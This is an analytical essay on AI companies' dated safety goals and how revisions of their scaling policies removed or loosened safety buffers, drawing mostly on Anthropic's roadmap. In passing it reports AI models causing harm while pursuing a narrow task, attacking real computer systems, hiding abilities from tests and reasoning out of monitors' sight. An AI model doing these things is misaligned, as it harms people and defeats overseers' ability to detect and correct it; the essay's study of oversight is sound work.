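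An error budget is harder to apply to AI safety, because it works only when failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to accept. An AI company could perhaps set one for the minutes when a monitoring system is down, but not for the catastrophes the monitoring is meant to prevent, which are too severe to accept, much like the failure of a pacemaker.

Outside enforcement did less in these cases than one might expect. It looks like the biggest difference between them and AI companies, which mostly decide for themselves how much room to leave. But the NHS ran its hospitals close to full despite national guidance. At NASA, outsiders were part of the problem, because managers clung to the Node 2 date for fear of losing White House and congressional support. Google's limits had no outside enforcer, but staff knew beforehand that using up the reserve would have a definite consequence.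 An outside enforcer probably helps only if it puts the reserve ahead of the deadline.

Competition makes a reserve more expensive for an AI company than for a public hospital, which risks little by having more empty beds than a nearby hospital. Google also has competitors, but an outage drives away its own users, so it has a selfish reason to care about reliability. In a serious AI accident, much of the harm could fall on people who were never the company's customers. Bain and colleagues compare the cost of an empty bed with the harm to a patient without one, and the result of such a comparison depends on whose losses it includes. A company that counts only its own losses will choose a smaller reserve than the public would want, even if it calculates those losses correctly.

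The amount of spare time in a plan can mislead an outsider, just as its finishing dates can. When NASA's managers regained a few days of margin, the schedule looked healthier, but staff had gained some of those days by shortening or postponing tests.

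## Dated safety goals and what became of them

Anthropic gives outsiders more information than NASA's schedule did. For each closed goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it keeps the original wording next to its own account of the outcome, so readers can compare what staff delivered with what the company promised.

Anthropic set its first eight goals on 19 February 2026, while it was replacing binding commitments in its scaling policy with plans it could change. It added two goals in April and two in October. The table draws on Anthropic's change log, whose latest entries date from 19 October, and its archive. The confidence levels come from the archive, which covers only closed goals.

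| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Met; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Plan a highly secure research environment (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September | Met on 30 September, without the physical security work |
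| Publish policy proposals for governing AI | 1 July 2026 | None given | None | Met; logged on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Renamed | Met on 30 September |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Wording changed on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
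| Automate attacks on the company's own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of misuse | 1 January 2027 | – | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | – | None | Open |
| Harden security across the company | 1 July 2027 | – | Two areas added on 19 October | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | – | None | Open |
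| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | – | None | Open |

Anthropic does not seem to have moved any dates quietly. Three of the February goals are still open, and their dates match both the ones Mowshowitz copied soon after the roadmap appeared and the ones in Anthropic's 5 May version. The one error in that version is in its main text, which gives 15 September for the secure research environment instead of the 30 September in its log. Anthropic corrected the main text in July, so anyone who compared only the main texts would wrongly count a second delay.

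### Three to six goals met out of seven

Anthropic grades six of its goals as met, one as retired and five as open. It met one of the six, the plan for the secure environment, only after moving the goal's date.

By a stricter standard, only three goals were met in full and on time. The data report and the automated attacks clearly met their first published dates. The verification prototype did too, if one accepts its new name. Anthropic had called the technique "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to be confident that outputs come from the right model.

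Two more goals were probably met on time, which would make five, but that depends on which date counts. Anthropic logged the start of the security projects one day after the deadline, but staff may have started them earlier. It logged the policy proposals a week late, but the document that fulfilled that goal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is dated June. The sixth goal, the secure environment, missed its first date by more than four months.

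Anthropic grades itself on all these goals, and for some it also judged whether the result was good enough. The goal for automated attacks required the system's findings to be "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find ways around its safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in every comparison, so that judgement looks easy. The hardening goal will be more difficult to grade from outside, because it requires completing a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap from the public.

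All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Many people could therefore challenge a false claim of success. Anthropic has also volunteered shortfalls that few outsiders could have discovered, which is a reason to take its other grades fairly seriously.

Even if every grade is right, seven closed goals are too few to establish how reliable the dates are. If each goal independently had a 60% chance of success, Anthropic would meet at least six of the seven about 16% of the time. With a 95% chance for each, it would miss at least one about 30% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't give percentages for "high" or "moderate" confidence, so nobody can check whether it succeeds as often as it expects to.

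The goals also differ greatly in difficulty. The two that Anthropic was highly confident of meeting involved choosing some projects and writing a report, and they came due within six weeks of the roadmap's first version. The three that would change how the company works from day to day are automated investigations, close monitoring of AI development, and broad hardening. All three are still open, and none is due yet. A good record on reports and prototypes is only weak evidence that a company will finish a large reorganisation on time.

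Of the six goals that were met, staff finished five within about a week of the deadline then in force. This fits both Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, and the suspicion that staff trim work to meet a deadline. The exception was the goal on automated attacks, which staff finished twelve weeks early even though Anthropic had called it a research problem with unpredictable progress.

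Finishing early can free people for other work, but it's unclear how Anthropic used this time. Anthropic says it will set new goals whenever it achieves old ones. When it removed this goal in October, it added policy goals and expanded its security goal, but added none for safeguards against misuse. Some of the staff may have moved to the automated investigations, which have the same 1 January deadline.

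### The security project that waited

The plan for a secure research environment is the clearest case of resources being moved from one safety goal to another. Anthropic planned to simulate, at a very small scale, how its main work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict limits on remote connections. In April it allowed about six weeks for Phase 1, an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed Phase 1 by 138 days to free people and resources for the broader hardening goal.

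Anthropic says in the roadmap that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It attributed the delay instead to finding a better use for the resources. That may be true, since hardening existing systems protects them now and the experimental project was meant for later. But the two explanations overlap, because Anthropic lacked the slack to do both pieces of work at the speed it wanted. It could presumably have completed Phase 1 in May if it had been willing to slow the hardening.

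By 30 September, staff had in some respects done more than the original Phase 1 required. They had built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow work down, listed the necessary controls, and begun putting them into use. They had not focused on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work". Other priorities had therefore first delayed the project and then narrowed its scope, but an outsider who looked only at the revised date would conclude that the goal had been met on time.

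The delay may have mattered more than Anthropic expected. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". Those plans cover only part of its work, so they don't show that the earlier doubts were wrong. But if Phase 1 helped to change the company's mind, finishing it in May could have led to that change months earlier.

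It is also hard to tell how much the hardening goal gained from the resources moved in May. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to the goal, because it was building more data centres of its own. The target date is still 1 July 2027, so the team has less spare time unless those resources had put it well ahead. The "strong majority" wording lets staff drop a few items and still meet the goal.

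### The alignment goal that ended early

The goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" was due on 1 October 2026. The Constitution is Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under the goal, Anthropic would keep the document up to date, check a sample of its training data for conflicts with it, and assess each important model's behaviour against it. The assessments would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Staff would also look for flaws in the company's arguments that its models were safe, probably by testing whether the assessments could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave.

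On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" to think about which goals work best for alignment. It reported a mixed result. The Constitution was up to date, the assessments were routine, and all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Staff had tested the safety arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not use interpretability, which included most of this testing, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability. Yet it delivered the interpretability research, while the more familiar testing fell short. Anthropic had warned in the same passage that its tests so far were too limited to count as thorough. This is only one goal, so it can't prove that the company is overconfident.

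Anthropic gives no reason for the shortfall. It may have been short of staff, especially after a summer of security incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published seven weeks before the goal ended, Anthropic said that several of these incidents reflected two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The people who would have tested the safety arguments may have been investigating them instead. It is equally possible that the team came to think other work was more useful, and the log is consistent with either explanation.

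Anthropic also stopped the routine check of its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. A later rerun also found nothing. If the check duplicated other reviews, dropping it was a sensible way to free up staff. But the incidents were failures of behaviour, and a model can behave badly even if its training data contains no obvious conflict with the Constitution. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the problems behind the incidents are under control.

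In July Anthropic had already changed the rule for updating the public Constitution. The deadline was originally 90 days after a relevant internal update. It is now 90 days after the company starts using a model trained on the updated text, internally or with customers. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording starts the 90 days later. This promise is the only part of the goal with a time limit that the company says it will keep at a minimum.

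A company can drop a dated goal and still continue the work. After the data report in March, Anthropic decided in May not to set a follow-up goal, since it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. Four months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a way for businesses to keep their data in storage they control while Anthropic still checks for misuse. The company developed it with more than 100 customers and promised to introduce it in phases from "later this fall". Until then, eligible customers could use two of its most capable models with no data kept. The project clearly moved forward, but because it had no public date, outsiders cannot tell whether it was early or late, or how long Anthropic had originally expected to go without the new checks.

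### Whether the safeguards will come before the danger

A safety goal can be met on schedule and still come too late. The target date for broad hardening is 1 July 2027, but Anthropic's forecast for automating the work of top research teams starts in early 2027. If "early" means January to March, the hardening could finish three to six months after models become capable enough that stealing or sabotaging them would be especially damaging.

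Anthropic did not overlook this, since it does not list broad hardening among the goals it expects to have finished by then. Security improvements also take effect one at a time, so much of the protection may be in place long before July. And "plausible, as soon as" describes the early end of a range. If the capability were equally likely to arrive in any month of 2027 or 2028, it would have a 25% chance of arriving before the hardening was due. That figure is only an illustration, but 25% would be a high risk to accept for a company's main security effort.

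More recent measurements make the early dates harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The remaining tasks may be much harder to automate, so extrapolating the trend to 100% would be a mistake.

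The gap is wider for alignment, because the roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since 19 October. Anthropic still says it expects to be doing "systematic alignment audits" consistently when research becomes automated, but it no longer has a public target for them. It plans to publish more of its thinking.

Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection. He thinks the goals are worth meeting but would not prepare Anthropic for the main danger of automated research, which is that capabilities could improve too fast for anyone to control. The goals concentrate on theft, sabotage, misuse and monitoring. Anthropic partly accepted this in October, when it added the goal on the pace of AI development and wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". However, it can meet that goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it is nearly certain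 to meet the goal, and doing so will prove little.

A company can also add time by delaying the capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. The essay outlines possible laws, including support for embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, so it addresses much of the two open policy goals.

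Reports differ on what Anthropic has delayed. A TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay in the model's release, which Amodei may extend if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

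The danger from automated research begins when a company uses a model internally, so delaying only the release would not postpone it. Delaying pre-training postpones the model itself. This should give the roadmap's two safeguards due on 1 January at least six more weeks before the next model needs them, provided that further training of existing models does not reach the same capability first. Making the start of training depend on safety progress also creates a consequence for late safety work, which the roadmap's dates alone do not.

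### Two alignment goals measured in years

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

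The four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027, but the organisation responsible for the goal was gone less than a quarter of the way through. A buffer of a few months would not have helped. Besides a deadline, a long-term goal needs people and resources that survive a change of leadership.

Anthropic's comparable goal came from Amodei, who argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that nobody could stop the progress of AI, but people could influence the order in which its parts arrived. He wanted a better understanding of models to come before the most powerful systems. According to Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, the target is for Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

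On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret. Over the previous year it had moved much of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

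The team also had more urgent work to do. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. The interpretability team also put a lot of work into investigating why models had attacked real computer systems. Lindsey mentions no separate reserve for these investigations, so some of the capacity for them probably came from long-term research.

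Anthropic may still be pursuing the 2027 goal despite the change in the team's priorities. The change may even help, because detecting problems is closer to the team's new priorities than to its old ones. Whether Anthropic meets the goal also depends on what "by 2027" means. If the deadline is the start of the year, Anthropic has about four weeks left and is unlikely to succeed, but a deadline at the end of 2027 would give the team another year.

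Besides a shortage of time, another possible explanation for the change is the difficulty of the research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar turn at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions the team could test. Two rival teams changed course in the same direction, so the original research programme was probably harder than its supporters had hoped. More slack would have given both teams more time, but it might not have made full understanding achievable.

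### OpenAI's dates for automating research

OpenAI has also set public dates for capabilities. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reports that in October 2025 chief executive Sam Altman announced targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information attributes the more exact date of March 2028 to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

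On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first target met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. OpenAI made this judgment "according to our measurements", so it assessed itself, as Anthropic does. In its data for the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with working under direction, but a stricter definition of an intern might have required less help.

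OpenAI met this date the same summer it paused some training for safety reasons. Capability goals have an advantage over safety goals because the company can use and sell the result, and customers will complain if it doesn't work. A safety test that is less thorough than planned may have no visible effect for years. But OpenAI's one success does not show that capability goals are generally easier to meet, and Anthropic met most of its safety goals as well.

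OpenAI says in a post that it is making strong progress towards the March 2028 goal. The post sets no date by which alignment must be good enough for such a system. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace and does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. It promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

One argument for leaving the safety goal undated is that "when it is safe" is a better condition for proceeding than "by March 2028", because a date can pass with the problem unsolved. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the capability date will move whenever safety needs more time, and the plan has as much slack as it needs. But staff who have a date for capability and none for safety tend to give more attention to the dated goal, as happened with Node 2 at NASA. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*,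 quotes Pachocki's own warning that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

The new goal keeps part of Superalignment's purpose, since OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, much as the 2023 team had intended. But Superalignment aimed to solve the alignment problem by July 2027. The new goal is to have the researcher eight months after that, and reaching it would not by itself solve the problem.

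### Companies without a public list

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to publish a comparable list of dated safety goals. They have occasionally made promises about documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, all four joined other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. These promises included no dates for finishing particular safeguards.

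A company without public dates may have good internal ones, perhaps with generous buffers. It may also have missed them all. Anthropic's delayed security project and incomplete alignment goal make it look worse than such a company only because Anthropic published its plans. Ranking companies by the number of known delays would therefore punish openness, since a company could easily keep a clean record by not publishing dates.

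When xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months. It released the revision in August. The public can tell that the revision was late because xAI had set a specific deadline rather than promising a revision "in due course".

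## How revisions of the safety frameworks changed their buffers

A company can change how much room for error its safety plan has by rewriting the plan, without missing a deadline. In their first safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to test models at fixed steps in effective compute, a measure that accounts for both added hardware and better algorithms. By March 2026 all three had dropped those steps. Small edits removed other buffers and attracted much less attention than Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause.

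### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Staff were supposed to design the tests with a sixfold buffer, so that they would give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

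If a model falls just short of the alarm in one test, effective compute may have grown fourfold by the next, leaving a factor of only 6/4 = 1.5 before the danger. At ninefold growth a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's worked example, that remainder would last log 1.5 / log 9 years, or a little over two months, compared with ten months for the full buffer. At double the pace, it would last about one month. In that time the company would have to confirm the result and either finish the safeguards or stop training.

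Anthropic's 2023 policy also came close to specifying a financial reserve. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, quote its promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Anthropic gave no amount, but a company that took the clause seriously would, for example, avoid contracts it could pay for only by releasing its next model on time.

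### More time for testers and less warning

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy and reported the results on its policy page. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

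In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy, keeping the fourfold step in effective compute between evaluations but doubling the three-month interval to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The teams finished almost on schedule but the quality of their work suffered, as one would expect of teams with no spare time.

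The extra time for testers used up part of the threshold buffer. At the normal pace, waiting six months between tests instead of three leaves four months of the ten-month buffer instead of seven. At double the pace, the buffer lasts only five months, so a six-month wait would outlast it. The fourfold step would have required a test after about four months, however, leaving one month. Better tests may have justified the smaller margin, since frequent testing gives no warning if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

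In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and instead required staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold and to give informal estimates of how it might improve. The company explained that the science of testing was too immature to set a precise buffer size. That was honest, given that one domain had never had the buffer, but uncertainty about how large a buffer needs to be is usually a reason to make it bigger.

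### Three smaller changes in 2025

Anthropic still promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but by March 2025 its policy no longer included a commitment to arrange its finances so that it could. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that Anthropic's had been the only one with such a commitment.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each level. It had committed to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this commitment, saying that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which no longer guaranteed staff a head start on writing tests.

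In May 2025, shortly before it needed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with deep technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft would hardly affect that danger. It put ASL-3 protections into use later that month. The argument may be right, but narrowing a requirement just before it falls due makes it easier to meet on time, as postponing the deadline would.

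### The rewrite of February 2026

Until version 3.0, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to 2023, when Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own while making the case for regulation to the US government.

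Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has no general promise to pause. Anthropic moved its most demanding security requirement, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. This requirement roughly matches Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals do.

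It also replaced the fourfold step with a schedule, under which Risk Reports come out every three to six months, whatever the pace of research. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise ninefold in six months, which is more than the old buffer. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed.

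Anthropic also removed an early warning threshold for automated research when it rewrote its policy. The previous policy had one threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed the lower threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that earlier thresholds may be sensible. Mowshowitz wanted one somewhere between the current model's abilities and a doubling of the pace of progress.

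Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July, and has not restored the promise to pause. In April it clarified that it could still pause in other cases. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### A threshold met by forecast

In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will treat the threshold for automated research as met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of progress. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The word "expect" partly restores the function of the old buffer, because the company can treat the threshold as met before the acceleration appears in its data.

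Anthropic has already used this wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the one to investors was about the direction of the company's research.

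It is unclear how much warning the forecast gives, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or when it expected them. It also told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Among the safeguards planned for this threshold, close monitoring of internal AI development had a target date seven weeks after the announcement, and broad security improvements had one nearly eight months after.

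In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Still, a result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 leaves almost no buffer for measurement error.

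METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. An outside review that takes this long can correct the public record, but it will probably come too late to change how a company handles a model it is already using.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training, or about every four months if effective compute grew ninefold a year. The April 2025 version drops this step and calls for tests of the frontier models OpenAI plans to release and of updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also drops the Low and Medium risk levels, keeping only High and Critical. Reaching Medium had not blocked a model's release, but it had been a sign to staff that the model might reach High next.

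The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, but a careless competitor can still reduce the protection OpenAI requires. This is most likely during a close race, when staff also have the least time.

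OpenAI added requirements around this framework in 2026 but was still using its levels in September, when it placed Astra at Critical.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company wanted an "adequate" safety buffer between the test result that would raise an alarm and the dangerous level of capability, but did not say how large it should be. The buffer would have to cover more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

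In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced these steps with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. That version lets staff test more often or adjust the alert threshold if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is sensible, but the buffer's size isn't stated, so outsiders can't tell whether it has become too small. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

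| Company | Buffer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sixfold gap between alarm and danger | Informal estimates from October 2024 | Removed |
| Anthropic | Test at every fourfold rise in effective compute | Kept in 2024, dropped in February 2026 | Removed |
| Anthropic | Test every three months | Six months from 2024; Risk Reports every three to six months from 2026 | Loosened |
| Anthropic | Finances that could support a pause | Missing by March 2025 | Removed |
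| Anthropic | Tests for the next safety level ready in advance | Dropped in March 2025 | Removed |
| Anthropic | Early threshold for automated research | Dropped in February 2026 | Removed |
| Anthropic | Promise to pause if safeguards are late | Only in two situations that depend on rivals, from February 2026 | Loosened |
| Anthropic | Alarm based on expected progress | In the July 2026 version | Added |
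| Anthropic | Up to 30 days to complete a Risk Report | From July 2026 | Added |
| OpenAI | Test at every doubling of effective compute | Absent from April 2025 | Removed |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before releasing a High model | Exception for rivals' releases from April 2025 | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind | Test at every sixfold rise and every three months | "Regularly" from February 2025 | Loosened |
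| Google DeepMind | Alarm before the dangerous level | Still no stated size | Kept |

The table lists more removed buffers than added ones, but the changes differ greatly in importance. It leaves out new protections that aren't buffers, such as outside reviews and public explanations of risk.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, had also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He now thinks that promising to pause was a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

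1. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years.
2. Most people took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.
3. A pause by one company would probably not make the world safer. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. The evidence of danger would also probably be too weak to persuade governments, so the company would seem to be crying wolf.
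4. If declaring a threshold crossed means a ruinous pause, staff feel pressure to decide that it hasn't been crossed. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.
5. People do more when a goal is ambitious but achievable. An impossible goal leaves them choosing between long shots and ordinary gradual improvement.

He concludes that a company should separate what it can realistically do itself from what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low.

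Karnofsky's best example of an achievable goal is the effort to stop people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes the policy got these people to cooperate, although he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort. He saw much less urgency when the company turned to the next safety level.

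The claim that the requirement was out of reach is stronger for some security levels than for others. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky says that standards such as RAND's Security Level 5 aren't currently possible. The requirement that Anthropic moved to its industry list was closer to Level 4. Meeting it may still have been impossible within two years at the speed Anthropic wanted to work. But Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks between May and October, which suggests that it may underestimate what it can achieve.

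Events since February give some support to Karnofsky's claim about pressure on staff. Under the old policy, as he understood it, crossing the higher research threshold would have required a pause or slowdown. Nine months after removing that consequence, Anthropic declared a similar threshold met. But its models had improved a great deal by then, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such a risk. Pressure to play down progress may also have other sources. METR thought the public Risk Report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic said it had withheld some information because publishing it could help other developers.

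Anthropic's record on its roadmap goals is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a company that chooses goals it can reach will reach more of them. Nobody has measured how much risk the work removes compared with what staff would have done under a stricter rule, which is the comparison that matters.

### What the critics wanted instead

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They expected it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway probably would not. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to keep the promise and fall behind, or to use the promise's exception and be tempted to argue that its models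 added little risk. They preferred Anthropic to admit openly what it would not do.

They also proposed that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Karnofsky's general reply to such ideas is that rigid commitments can tie people to work that later turns out not to matter. That is a good reason not to promise a particular security measure years ahead, but a weaker objection to a minimum number of safety staff, because managers could still move them to the most urgent work. Such a minimum would stop the company from covering delays elsewhere with safety staff, though it would not by itself create slack if everyone were fully booked.

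Mowshowitz was more hostile. He objected that nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic no longer had a mechanism to ensure it could physically pause. He wanted a firm commitment to keep that ability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still refuse a release, but the policy sets no condition that requires them to do so.

Mowshowitz also thought that reports every three to six months were too infrequent for a company releasing a model about every two months, though he worried less after noticing that Anthropic would publish additional analyses of new models. He accepted that a report may be more honest if its conclusions can't block a release, which is close to Karnofsky's argument about pressure. But someone would still have to act on the report, and he did not trust Anthropic to do so when the stakes were high.

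Collman and colleagues made a more basic criticism in April 2025, before the rewrite. They published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but they spoke only for themselves. They argued that AI companies prepare for dangers they can list and leave too little room for those they have missed. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, especially if the model can hide it. They pointed to nuclear power stations, where engineers use several layers of protection so that a station can often recover even from several unprecedented failures.

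They wanted companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from unknown causes, and to stop if it exceeded the expected benefits. They argued that even a guess is better than no number, because others can challenge it. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but the policy doesn't require a probability or set a limit.

A numerical estimate can also create false confidence, as NASA's estimate of the foam risk did, and an estimate of unknown AI risks would be based on even less data. This is a reason to publish a wide range and plan for its upper end rather than have no buffer.

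### Whether there was any slack to remove

In the rewrite, Anthropic mostly admitted that it had no slack for the highest safeguards. Nothing in the policy suggests that Anthropic had the money or staff to stop for years, and the company had deleted the promise to plan for a pause at least eleven months before it deleted the promise to pause. Keeping an unfunded promise would not have protected anyone if the company was always going to use its exception. Some of the smaller buffers were more useful, because the sixfold gap, the early research threshold and the head start on new tests could all have given staff more time without stopping the company for years.

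Under the old promise, a model also had to wait if its safeguards were late. Now Anthropic can go ahead and explain the risk in a report. This change matters even for short delays, which Anthropic can evidently absorb, given the six-week delay that Johnson and others reported. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now argues for slowing down.

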